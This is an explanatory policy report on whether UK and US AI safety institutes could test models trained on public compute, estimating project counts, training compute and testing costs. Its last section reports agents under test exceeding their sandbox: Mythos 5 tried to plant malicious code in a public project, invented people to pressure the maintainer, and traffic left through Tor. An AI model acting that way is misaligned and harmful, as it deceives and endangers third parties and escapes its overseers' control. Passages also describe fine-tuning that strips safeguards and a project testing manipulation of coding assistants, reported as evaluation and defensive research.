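# Whether government safety institutes can test the models trained on public compute

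## What would the institutes be asked to test?

An AI safety institute is a government body that examines advanced AI models for dangers to the public. Its staff give a model hard tasks in fields such as hacking, biology and chemistry, try to get past the developer's safeguards, and report their findings to the developer and their government. Britain founded the first one in November 2023, and the United States followed within months. Neither institute licenses models or can block a release. They test models that developers agree to share with them and models that anyone can download.

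Public compute is computing power for AI that a state owns, pays for or allocates, such as time on a national supercomputer or credits for a commercial cloud service. The main American programme is the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers compute, data and models. Britain has the AI Research Resource (AIRR), a group of public supercomputers that includes Isambard-AI and Dawn. The European Union and its member states buy and run supercomputers together through EuroHPC. A project that wins time on one of these machines receives an allocation, usually counted in GPU-hours. One GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour.

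One proposal is for the state to grant compute only on condition that a safety institute tests the models trained on it. The institutes' workload would depend on which models the condition covers and who builds them.

### From an allocation to a model

Training a model means adjusting its weights, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, using large quantities of data. Engineers measure the computation used in FLOP, the number of arithmetic operations performed. Fine-tuning is a shorter round of training that adapts an existing model to a particular purpose, such as answering medical questions in Welsh. In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the weights, so anyone can download, run and further fine-tune the model, and nobody can undo the release.

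A testing rule has to define "the resulting model." A team that trains from scratch on its allocation produces a new model, along with many saved intermediate versions. A team that downloads a strong open-weight model and fine-tunes it on chemistry papers may use a tiny fraction of the compute and end up with the more dangerous system, because most of the capability came with the download. Fine-tuning can also weaken a model's safeguards, sometimes unintentionally. Many allocations yield no new model, since the users run existing ones or study how they work. A rule that covered only models trained from scratch would miss the chemistry model, while one that covered every altered set of weights would include even student experiments.

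### Two institutes, several names

The British institute began as a taskforce that Rishi Sunak's government set up in 2023, and it became the AI Safety Institute around the time of the Bletchley Park summit on AI risks that November. In February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed it the AI Security Institute (AISI). He explained in a written statement, UK Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025), that the new name better fitted the staff's concern with weapons, cyber-attacks and crimes such as fraud, and that their work had never centred on free speech or on what counts as bias. He also promised tests of models "wherever they come from, open or closed". AISI lists testing before and after public release among its tasks. It also has priority access to the AIRR, so it already shares machines with people whose models it might one day have to examine.

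In July 2026, Andy Burnham's new administration disbanded the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, which had housed AISI. According to Computer Weekly's *House of Lords questions Andy Burnham’s AI plans*, the minister Ruth Anderson told peers that AISI would join the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet. Two bodies that hand out British compute went to a new business department instead. They are UK Research and Innovation, the public research funder through which academics apply for AIRR time, and the Sovereign AI Unit, which backs British AI companies. One department could previously have made testing a condition of access to that compute, but now two would have to agree.

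According to Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand*, the Biden administration established the US AI Safety Institute in November 2023 under an executive order on AI. It began work in 2024 inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's measurement agency. On 3 June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that it would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained that national security had been used as a pretext for censorship and regulation, and promised that "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards". CAISI still had a testing role. It was to make voluntary agreements with private developers, run unclassified evaluations of "demonstrable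 risks" in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, and assess foreign models.

CAISI's latest renaming followed from Executive Order 14434, which President Trump signed on 29 September 2026, the date of the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the subject. The order requires federal agencies to write "super intelligence" and "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" and "AI" on websites and in reports, correspondence and policy documents. Agencies need not alter earlier regulations, contracts or grants, according to the order's text as reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*. CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI, most likely in the two weeks after the order, since Reuters used the new name on 12 October in a story that appeared as CNA's *US AI testing agency officials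 to move to White House*. This report uses CAISI for the body both before and after the change.

The centre's work stayed the same. The list of duties on NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* page repeats the 2025 list almost word for word, with "SI" in place of "AI". Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) points out that the order changes no statute and puts no obligation on private parties. It adds that one provision could matter later, because it requires the president's science adviser to propose a legal definition of "super intelligence" by late November 2026. Congress could adopt that definition in place of the existing definition of AI. Mondaq's *Executive Order Rebrands AI As "Super Intelligence"* lists laws that the proposal might affect, including those behind NIST's AI standards work and federal research at the National Science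 Foundation and the Department of Energy. American testing and public compute both depend partly on those laws.

CAISI's lines of authority are not entirely clear. According to the story that CNA carried, The Information, a technology news site, had learned of a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would report to the science adviser, Michael Kratsios, and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross. In November, *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026), by Garance Burke of the Associated Press, cited two former officials who said the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some critics fear that the administration could alter or mute findings to suit the industry, while others think that closeness to the president might bring prominence and money. The fear of interference would be greater if public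 compute came with a testing condition, since an applicant who lost compute over a bad result would want to know that the examiners had no political instructions.

### What the institutes test today

Some developers give the institutes access to their models before release. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements under which CAISI evaluates models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before deployment. The institutes can test open-weight models without such an agreement because their staff can download them. According to NIST, CAISI evaluated the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026. CAISI later assessed GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai had released on 16 June.

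The simplest tests are benchmarks, fixed sets of questions with a scoring rule. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) describes DualChem, a new benchmark that the company Scale AI built with CAISI. It holds 600 chemistry questions whose answers could be used for good or harm, and Scale has run about 30 leading models on it. The models answered roughly half the questions correctly, and the best answered about 67%. They mostly answered even the questions they recognised as potentially dangerous. Scale and CAISI want to know how much a model helps a novice, which they call uplift, but scores on written questions are only indirect evidence of that because the test involves no laboratory work. Scale keeps the questions private because models learn widely distributed tests.

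These examples are highly capable commercial models. CAISI's official description mentions "commercial SI systems", and its agreements are with private developers, so a university's model may fall outside its remit. Kyle's promise to test models from anywhere gives AISI more room. Extending either institute's testing to models trained on public compute would therefore add a new class of developer to its work, and CAISI would probably need a new instruction from the Commerce Department.

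### The case for a testing condition, and the case against

Supporters of making testing a condition of access to public compute can argue that it would give governments leverage. Both institutes depend on the goodwill of companies, which could stop cooperating. A state that owns the machine can decline to lend it, and it needs no new statute to do so, because allocations already come with an agreement to which officials can add a clause. Officials would also get early notice, because applicants for large allocations have to explain what they plan to build and how many GPU-hours they need months before there is anything to test. Supporters can also argue that the government shares responsibility for models trained on its machines. If one of these models helps someone carry out a cyberattack, the government can't credibly describe it as a private product in which it had no part.

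Opponents can point to the delay that testing would cause. In the Lords debate on the dismantled technology department, which Computer Weekly reported, the crossbench peer Lionel Tarassenko estimated that 12 months covers three generations of frontier models, the most capable of their day. On his figure a generation lasts four months, so a two-month wait for a test would take up half of one. A doctoral student would lose less commercially from a delay but may have a thesis deadline.

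The harder objection to answer is that a testing requirement would deter some developers more than others. A company with money can avoid the test by renting processors from a commercial cloud, which an academic without money cannot do. Unless the public offer is much better than the market's, the requirement will apply to the people whose projects carry the least risk and drive away the developers it was meant for. Its success therefore depends on how much strong developers want the state's processors. A start-up that could not otherwise afford thousands of processors would accept the test in return for free use of them, but hardly anyone would accept it for a modest discount.

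Timing weakens the leverage too. The state grants compute before training, but an institute can test the model only afterwards, when the user has spent the GPU-hours. The user would promise to submit the model before release, and the state could punish a breach by refusing later allocations or reclaiming money. Neither remedy brings back published weights. Officials could hold part of an allocation until an intermediate version passed a test. That would give them a real sanction but interrupt the training run. They would also have to write down what follows from a bad result, or the developer could learn that its model is dangerous and still be free to publish it.

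### Three kinds of user

An institute's workload depends far more on who uses the public computers than on the computers themselves. Researchers with small allocations are the largest group of users, and the United States plans to add more of them. *The National Science Foundation is building out the government’s AI research infrastructure* (Kelley, 2026) reports a new centre that will help the foundation widen access to computing power. Hardly any of these researchers' projects will produce a model worth weeks of expert attention, but someone has to find the ones that do. The burden is therefore in intake and sorting, and it grows with the number of projects even if every model turns out to be harmless.

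Few organisations build state-backed national models, and their projects are large and public. An early case is BLOOM, a multilingual open-weight model that an international group of researchers trained on the French state's Jean Zay supercomputer in 2022. Such a model may need tests in languages other than English, and its sponsors will often want to publish the weights on a date that a minister has announced. The government then both funds the model and tests it. Some states also build AI systems for their own use. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) on the Genesis Mission describes a Department of Energy platform for AI-driven experiments that draws on the national laboratories' supercomputers. A condition written for outside applicants might not cover it.

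Frontier developers would submit the fewest models, and theirs would be the hardest to test. Several already show their models to the institutes, so a testing condition would mainly make voluntary tests compulsory and would add fewer new tests than a list of companies suggests. Six technology companies, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, also signed a voluntary accord with the president on 29 September 2026 that, according to Arnold & Porter, includes an independent external auditor or evaluator. Few of these companies depend on public processors, but they may want public land for a data centre, or a power connection. A rule that applied only to compute allocations would not cover a company that wanted only land or power. To cover it, the requirement would have to be written into a lease or a planning agreement.

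### What the terms of access require now

There appears to be no published condition that makes access to NAIRR, the AIRR or EuroHPC compute depend on a government safety test. Public supercomputing programmes usually ask applicants for a scientific case, proof of eligibility and a final report. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them for serious risks, wherever the models were trained, but it does not require developers to submit them to a British or American institute.

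The institutes' descriptions of their own work support this reading. Neither NIST's list of CAISI's duties nor the AI Security Institute's description of its tasks includes checking models trained on public compute. The omission isn't proof, and an individual grant or lease could contain a stricter clause. The nearest precedent is in purchasing. NIST reports that CAISI has a memorandum of understanding with the General Services Administration, the federal government's purchasing agency, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI. Those evaluations protect the government as a customer, whereas a condition on public compute would protect the public from something the government had helped to make.

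American policy on frontier models also relies on consent. In the White House's June order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the president refuses to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Early testing under the order is voluntary, and heise online's *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else* explains that the National Security Agency, an intelligence agency, uses a secret benchmark to decide which models count as frontier. Officials could avoid the president's objection by presenting a condition on public compute as a term of a subsidy that nobody has to accept. Arnold & Porter expect that the accord's voluntary commitments may appear in contracts and procurement terms, and an allocation agreement could include them too.

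## How many models could public compute produce?

A testing clause in the allocation agreements would cover every project on a public machine, so an estimate of the testing workload has to start with the number of projects. The programmes publish that number fairly regularly, but they publish much less about what the projects produce.

### How large the programmes are

NAIRR began as a pilot in January 2024. By September 2026 it had supported over 800 research projects, according to the National Science Foundation (NSF), which leads it. Bruch (2026), in *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem*, counts about 900 research teams and educators over the first two and a half years. The NSF figure works out to about 300 research projects a year.

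The NAIRR pilot's machines are modest. *Getting Access to NAIRR Pilot Resources* (Dahan, Michael and colleagues, 2026) lists five systems with Nvidia's H100, a processor widely used to train AI, or the closely related Grace Hopper chip. They have 1,360 of these processors in total, including 608 in the largest system, Vista in Texas. Most of the other federally funded GPUs on the list are older and slower. Companies also contribute cloud credits, but the offers from Nvidia, Amazon and Google were on pause in January 2026.

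More machines are on the way. NSF has announced $100 million for up to ten state and regional hubs, which will pool money from states, universities, companies and charities. Utah already has a machine of the kind these hubs might buy, with 264 Nvidia H200 processors. *Unlocking AI Research Opportunities with the NSF NAIRR Pilot* (Atkins, Miller and Cuma, 2026) puts the cost of the five-year public-private partnership behind it at $50 million. Ten hubs of that size would together have nearly twice as many modern processors as the five NAIRR systems. Each hub would have its own operator and access agreement, so a testing clause would have to go into all ten agreements.

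The Genesis Mission should produce fewer but larger models than NAIRR, because its users will mostly be the Department of Energy's laboratories and their industrial partners. In October 2025 the department announced Solstice, a machine with 100,000 Nvidia processors, for Argonne National Laboratory. There appears to be no published count of the models that the mission has trained or plans to train.

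The consultancy London Economics found that 43 universities ran 414 projects on Britain's AI Research Resource (AIRR) during its first phase. Salmon (2026), in *The AI Research Resource and the UK's compute needs*, reports that capacity was sufficient in that period but that demand has begun to strain it, partly because the Sovereign AI Unit now gives start-ups time on the machines. DSIT's *Cambridge supercomputer set to get 6 times more powerful* (2026) says that Dawn alone had supported over 350 projects by January 2026, after about two years of service. The two counts overlap, so they can't be added together. A cautious estimate for the whole AIRR is 200 projects a year.

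The government has promised more than £1 billion to make the AIRR twenty times larger by 2030. DSIT's *A decisive shift to power British AI* adds a £750 million national AI supercomputer, also due in 2030. If the average project stayed the same size, a twentyfold expansion would raise the number of projects from 200 a year to 4,000. Projects will probably grow too, since users tend to ask for more compute when they can get it, so 4,000 is closer to an upper limit than a forecast.

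Demand forecasts are a poor guide to how many models public compute could produce. Salmon also describes a report by the consultancy Technopolis, which estimates current British demand at 33 to 40 billion H100-hours a year and expects 1.1 trillion by 2031. Even the lower current figure would require about 3.8 million H100s running around the clock. Isambard-AI has 5,448 processors and can supply at most 48 million hours a year. Since Technopolis also estimates that national programmes meet around 15% of demand, either its total is far too high or it measures something other than hours on real machines.

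Europe has a larger public network. EuroHPC has selected nineteen AI Factories, centres that combine a supercomputer with support for start-ups and researchers, and its biggest machine, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Grace Hopper chips. India subsidises processors in private data centres instead of building one national machine. In April 2025 it chose the start-up Sarvam AI to build a national language model and promised it 4,096 H100s for six months. A testing condition on British or American public compute would not require either country's institute to test these models, but both schemes show what a government can do by concentrating its compute on a few projects.

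### What an allocation can train

The compute used in a training run is the number of processors multiplied by the peak speed of each one, the running time in seconds, and the utilisation, which is the share of peak speed that the training achieves in practice. Utilisation is below 100% because processors wait for data from memory or from each other, and because runs crash and restart. An H100 can perform about 10^15 operations per second at the numerical precision developers commonly use for training, and 35% is a reasonable utilisation for a competent team.

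Take a university group with four computers, each holding eight GPUs, for a month. It has 32 processors running for 30 days, or 2.6 million seconds:

32 × 10^15 × 2.6 million × 0.35 ≈ 3 × 10^22 FLOP

The group has used about 23,000 GPU-hours. OpenAI needed roughly ten times as much compute in 2020 to train GPT-3, the predecessor of the models behind ChatGPT. The group could train a small language model from scratch, or a good specialised model for images or molecules.

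Now suppose the government gave one project all 5,448 chips of Isambard-AI for 90 days, which is 7.8 million seconds:

5,448 × 10^15 × 7.8 million × 0.35 ≈ 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 500 times as much, and it exceeds the 10^25 FLOP threshold above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk. But it is less than a sixth of the 10^26 FLOP that the largest commercial training runs had passed by 2025.

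Both results depend on the assumed speed and utilisation. A 2024 study of NAIRR by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University used a lower speed. It equated 3.77 × 10^18 operations per second with about 5,000 H100s, which works out to 7.5 × 10^14 per processor. Using that speed would lower both results by a quarter, while a utilisation of 50% would raise them by about two-fifths. Neither change affects the conclusion.

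At 10^15 operations per second and 35% utilisation, one GPU-hour yields about 1.3 × 10^18 FLOP, so any allocation can be converted into an upper limit on a model's training compute. The smallest AIRR route, open to first-time users and people testing their code, gives a project up to 10,000 GPU-hours over three months, according to UKRI, the funder that runs it. The Rapid Access route gives small firms up to 20,000 hours, according to the University of Cambridge. One larger UKRI call offered between 50,000 and 150,000 hours per project, and another offered between 200,000 and a million.

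| Allocation | GPU-hours | FLOP, at most |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest AIRR route | 10,000 | 1.3 × 10^22 |
| AIRR Rapid Access for small firms | 20,000 | 2.5 × 10^22 |
| Four 8-GPU computers for a month | 23,000 | 2.9 × 10^22 |
| Top award in the medium UKRI call | 150,000 | 1.9 × 10^23 |
| Top award in the large UKRI call | 1,000,000 | 1.3 × 10^24 |
| All of Isambard-AI for 90 days | 11,800,000 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

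The figures apply to H100-class chips. Dawn's Intel processors run at a different speed, and few projects use their whole allocation on a single training run.

The budgets of these calls also limit the number of large projects. The large UKRI call had 8 million GPU-hours, enough for between 8 and 40 projects. The medium call had 2 million, enough for between 14 and 40. A further AIRR call has up to 8 million GPU-hours on Isambard-AI and accepts requests for 50,000 to 1.4 million, enough for between 6 and 160 projects. Spending all three budgets would fund between 28 and 240 projects. Projects could train a sizeable language model from scratch only if the number funded were near the lower end of that range, because each would then get more compute.

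NAIRR has spread its compute more thinly. CSET estimated that all the time allocated to AI projects on the pilot's first machines came to about 3.2 × 10^24 FLOP at full utilisation, enough to train one model like GPT-3.5 if a single project used all of it. At 35% utilisation the total drops to 1.1 × 10^24, slightly less than the top award in the large UKRI call could supply. The estimate leaves out later additions and 750,000 hours that had no assigned machine. Summit, a supercomputer that the Department of Energy planned to retire in October 2024, accounted for 87.5% of the estimated capacity. Vista, the largest of the H100-class systems that replaced it on the NAIRR list, could produce about 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP if one project had sole use of it for 90 days.

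Public machines are also falling behind. According to *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026), the training compute of notable AI models has been doubling roughly every five months. At that pace it grows twentyfold in about 22 months, whereas the AIRR is not due to grow twentyfold until 2030. Isambard-AI ranked eleventh among the world's supercomputers in November 2025 and fifteenth a year later.

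Solstice could reverse this for the United States. If the Department of Energy completes it at the announced size, using the whole machine for 90 days would give 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP even if its processors were only as fast as H100s, and they are newer and faster. One such project would put the government among the frontier developers.

### Models that came from public machines

The record so far is consistent with this calculation. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* cites the research group Epoch AI, which found that industry produced nearly 90% of the notable AI models of 2024 and identified none from academia. Most general-purpose language models trained on public machines came from national or international projects with a special claim on the hardware.

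BLOOM took about 4 × 10^23 FLOP on France's Jean Zay supercomputer. Switzerland's Apertus took far more. ETH Zurich, EPFL and the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre released it in September 2025 in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (another word for weights), after training it on the centre's Alps supercomputer. They also published the training data and code. The larger version learned from 15 trillion tokens, the fragments of words that language models process. Training takes about six operations for each parameter and each token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how the weights should change. The compute was therefore about

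6 × 70 billion × 15 trillion ≈ 6 × 10^24 FLOP

That comes to about 5 million GPU-hours on H100-class chips at 35% utilisation. Isambard-AI could supply enough for nine such runs a year if it did nothing else. No project could get 5 million hours through the AIRR calls described above, where the largest possible award is 1.4 million.

Apertus was not a frontier model when it came out, but a public machine could produce something closer to one. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 2.8 million GPU-hours for the final training run of its V3 model, which rivalled the best closed models of late 2024 on many benchmarks. Isambard-AI delivers that many hours in about three weeks. DeepSeek's figure leaves out the failed experiments and the research that made the run efficient, and few teams outside the large companies have comparable skill. Even so, the main obstacle to training a strong model on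 the AIRR is how officials divide its hours, which they could change with one decision. The Sovereign AI Unit, which exists to back national champions, has the most obvious reason to do so.

Most of the models on record are small and specialised. NSF's *NAIRR at 2 years* describes one that identifies crop pests, trained on more than 134 million pairs of images and descriptions, and another that plans radiation treatment for cervical cancer. Oak Ridge National Laboratory reports that six of its projects won computing time from NAIRR or a second federal programme to train foundation models for science. Foundation models are large models that serve as the base for many more specialised ones. New York University's engineering school announced a typical large NAIRR award of 50,000 GPU-hours on the Delta supercomputer for a project on vision models. Delta's older chips run at about a third of the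 speed of an H100, so the award amounts to roughly 2 × 10^22 FLOP.

In Britain, University College London and its partners used Isambard-AI in 2025 to adapt Nvidia's open Nemotron models to reason in Welsh. The project needed only a small fraction of the compute used to train Apertus because Nvidia had already trained the original models.

### Inherited capability

The same rule of six operations per parameter and token shows how cheap such an adaptation is. Suppose a team downloads an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters and fine-tunes it on 100 million tokens, a collection of several hundred long books:

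6 × 70 billion × 100 million ≈ 4 × 10^19 FLOP

This takes about 33 GPU-hours, so the smallest AIRR allocation, 10,000 hours, would cover about 300 such runs. Training the 70-billion-parameter Apertus took 150,000 times as much compute as one of these runs.

The size of a compute allocation roughly indicates a model's ability only when a team trains from scratch, because a fine-tuned model gets most of its ability from the model it starts from. Choosing projects for testing by GPU-hours would put a million-hour project that trained from scratch ahead of a 10,000-hour project that fine-tuned one of the best open models, even though the second would produce a far more capable model.

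Fine-tuning adds little general ability, but it can improve a model in one field and remove its safeguards. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Xiangyu Qi, Yi Zeng, Tinghao Xie and colleagues (2023) removed the safeguards of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo by fine-tuning it on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. They found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data also weakened the safeguards, though less.

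The more capable the open models are, the more danger a team inherits by starting from one. AISI reported in July 2026 that the leading open-weight models were four to seven months behind the leading closed ones on cyber tasks. Anyone who downloaded the best open model that month had roughly the hacking ability that the best closed models had between December 2025 and March 2026, and could fine-tune it within a day. The comparison did not cover biology and chemistry, where the lag may be longer or shorter. Many academics start from older or smaller open models because large ones need more memory, which puts them further behind the leading closed models.

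Fine-tuning is also cheap enough that a developer with little money could avoid the test by renting processors. At two or three dollars an hour, a common rental price in 2025, the 33 GPU-hours in the example cost about $100. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* cites a 2024 survey in which a typical academic could use about four GPUs at a time. Four GPUs could finish the job in about a day with a method that trains a small set of extra weights and leaves the original ones frozen. A malicious user doesn't need the state's supercomputer, so a test tied to public compute would mainly catch mistakes by honest users.

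Officials would at least know which projects to look at. NAIRR's application form already asks which models, datasets and software a project requires, so the proposal should name any open-weight base model. However, the six review criteria that Dahan and colleagues list cover matters such as feasibility, the team's experience and the need for the resources, and none concerns how the resulting model could be misused. A question about the base model and the subject of the fine-tuning data would take applicants a few minutes to answer.

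### From projects to dangerous models

Not every project trains or fine-tunes a general-purpose model, and neither NSF nor UKRI appears to publish the share that does. Researchers could work out the US share from the NAIRR website, which lists each project with its lead researcher and allocation.

Two small samples give some idea of how many projects train models. Atkins and colleagues list eight allocations connected with the University of Utah. Two clearly involve training new, specialised models, one for diagnosing blood disorders and the other for imitating physical simulations. Two study language models, one by measuring how compression affects them and the other by looking for misaligned behaviour. The other four cover infrastructure, teaching and a start-up project in medicinal chemistry. Three of the five projects in NSF's anniversary article train specialised models: the pest and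 cancer projects, and one that teaches AI systems to untie knots. A fourth lets researchers examine the internal workings of large models. The fifth, at the University of Louisiana at Lafayette, developed a tool called MalInstructCoder to test whether someone could manipulate coding assistants into inserting hidden malicious code.

None of the thirteen set out to train a general-purpose model from scratch, though two or three probably modified an existing one. The sample is small, and NSF chose its five for publicity. Even if the thirteen were a random selection, the true share training such a model from scratch could be as high as a fifth. The compute limits make a share that high very unlikely for models of any size, but they don't indicate how common fine-tuning is.

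NAIRR requires projects to make their research products openly available. A paper or code may satisfy this rule, but the rule also encourages researchers to publish weights. It would conflict with a testing condition, because a researcher whose model failed the test would have promised one part of the government to share the model and another to withhold it. NSF would have to write an exception before any such condition took effect.

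The table gives a low and a high assumption for each of these steps. The starting point is 500 projects a year, 300 from NAIRR and 200 from the AIRR, assuming one model per project.

| Stage | Low | High | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research projects a year | 500 | 500 | Published counts, averaged |
| Projects that train or alter a general-purpose model | 50 (10%) | 200 (40%) | Assumed; two or three of thirteen in the samples |
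| Projects that then release the weights | 25 (50%) | 180 (90%) | Assumed; NAIRR's rule on openness |
| Releases that could add to a serious danger | 0 or 1 (2%) | 18 (10%) | Assumed |

The last row is the least certain. No one has measured how many academic fine-tunes make a dangerous task easier than the base model already makes it, and the answer depends on how good the base models become. The range is still useful because it separates the dozens or hundreds of models a year that would need sorting from the perhaps one or two dozen at most that would need testing.

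Counting one model per project gives a low count. The smallest allocation allows hundreds of fine-tuning runs, and a careful researcher will try many settings before choosing one. If a rule covered every altered set of weights, 500 projects could produce tens of thousands of models a year. A rule that covered only the version a team intends to release would reduce the count to about one per project, and it would apply when harm to the public becomes possible.

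The table also leaves out specialised scientific models, some of which could be dangerous. A model that designs proteins or predicts the effects of genetic changes might help someone modify a pathogen, and tests written for chatbots would not detect this because the model can't hold a conversation. Public programmes pay for large specialised models, such as Oak Ridge's foundation models for science, and supercomputer centres have many users in biology. The danger depends on the model's field and training data, so a safety institute would need biologists to recognise it, and NAIRR's reviewers would need to know when to ask for help.

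Growth in the number of projects would add more to the first rows of the table than to the last. If the AIRR reached 4,000 projects a year and NAIRR stayed at 300, the high assumptions would give about 1,700 projects a year that train or alter a general-purpose model and about 150 potentially dangerous releases. Many of those projects would start from the same few open-weight models, so the institutes would repeatedly find the same inherited abilities, with small differences that someone would still have to check.

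## What does it take to test one model?

An institute could screen a new model in a day or spend weeks on a full evaluation. Screening is a mostly automated test used to decide whether a model needs more attention. In a full evaluation, experts look for the most dangerous things the model can do and test how well its safeguards hold. Neither AISI nor CAISI appears to publish how many staff-weeks a full evaluation takes, but AISI has published enough about individual steps to support an estimate.

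### Getting the model and running it

Testers first need access to the model. AISI receives unreleased models from the major developers under voluntary agreements, and political pressure can interrupt that access. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* mentions earlier reports that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until an American review was complete. AISI also disclosed in September 2026 that nobody outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1. The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, later said that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, but he named only Google's Gemini 4 Argon.

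Commercial models usually come with classifiers, filters that block dangerous requests and replies. Developers let AISI switch these off so its staff can see what the model itself can do. The developers don't explain how they trained the model, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a New York Times story that ran in The Star. Testers with little access or information are more likely to miss a danger or report one that isn't there.

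Access to a model trained on public compute would be legally simpler, because officials could write it into the allocation agreement, but testing the model would take more technical work. A company lets testers connect to a model running on its own servers, whereas a university would probably hand over the weights and the institute would have to run the model itself. At two bytes per parameter, the larger Apertus model takes up 140 gigabytes, more than one H100 can hold. The testers would also have to reproduce the prompt format used in training, since a capable model can look weak in the wrong format.

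### Question sets and agent tasks

The cheapest tests are automated question sets. AISI runs many of its tests in Inspect, an open-source framework that its staff wrote. Each test consists of a set of tasks, a procedure for putting them to the model, and a scorer that marks the answers. In November 2024 AISI published Inspect Evals, a collection of dozens of ready-made tests for the framework. Once the model is running, one engineer can start them all.

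Question sets can't show whether a model can carry out a long piece of work, so testers turn the model into an agent by adding software that lets it type commands, read the results and choose its next step. In a capture-the-flag task, the agent has to break into a small system and retrieve a hidden piece of text. AISI's suite has 71 of these tasks, and a model gets five attempts at each. An attempt can use up to 50 million tokens, counting everything the model reads and writes. According to AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, runs under that limit cost about $10 on average and never more than $60. At those prices, all 355 runs would cost around $3,600, and at most about $21,000, but the prices come from a subset of the tasks and from models released up to November 2025.

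Capture-the-flag tasks test one skill at a time, but a real intruder has to link many steps together. AISI therefore builds cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for an agent to attack. One of them, The Last Ones, imitates a corporate network and takes 32 steps to complete, from initial reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 16. Each attempt was limited to 100 million tokens, and the model was still making progress when it reached that limit.

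The simulated network had no defenders, and the test didn't penalize the agent for actions that would have set off alarms. AISI concluded only that the model could attack small, poorly protected networks once someone had given it a way in. Ten attempts also leave the success rate very uncertain. If a model succeeds in 3 of 10 attempts, the 95% confidence interval for its true success rate runs from about 7% to 65%.

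AISI's next range, Zero Energy, had defences and no deliberate way in. It simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. Its builders spent five months on it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (December 2026) reported results for three OpenAI models with their cyber safeguards disabled. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts. Its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all 11 attempts it completed, and the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

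Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours, used 73.1 million tokens and cost $168, or roughly $2.30 per million tokens. The median GPT-6 Astra run took 42.6 hours and cost $429. Eleven runs of that length would take almost three weeks if done one after another. Testers can shorten this by running several copies of the network at once, but they have to build and supervise the copies.

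Small errors in the set-up can also change what a test measures. AISI had intended the models to break in from outside, but a fault in the simulated router let both successful models reach internal systems without doing so. AISI plans to correct this and test the two starting positions separately, but the models' owners will probably have released new versions by then.

### Containing the test

AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how agents being tested became a danger to people outside the test. Until recently, evaluators' main security worry was that someone might steal an unreleased model. In July 2026, AISI staff ran seven models a total of 122 times on a new cyber range and an existing one to compare the two ranges. The agents worked inside virtual machines that separated them from AISI's other systems, but they had open internet access so they could download tools, as a human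 attacker would.

In 10 of the runs, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. It invented several people and used their accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. One agent left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

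The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's security staff noticed it on 28 July, when they saw data leaving through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. They stopped the runs within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm, though it admitted that several attempts failed only because people were vigilant. One cause was an error in the task instructions, which in some runs led the agent to treat the task as impossible within the rules. But agents also broke the rules in runs with correct instructions.

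AISI then paused its highest-risk cyber tests. It resumed most of its evaluation work around 1 October, roughly nine weeks after the discovery, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Several teams had worked on changes to its testing with help from the National Cyber Security Centre, the government's authority on computer security. Staff now have to justify internet access for each test. They also monitor runs as they happen and check that an agent can solve each task by the intended route.

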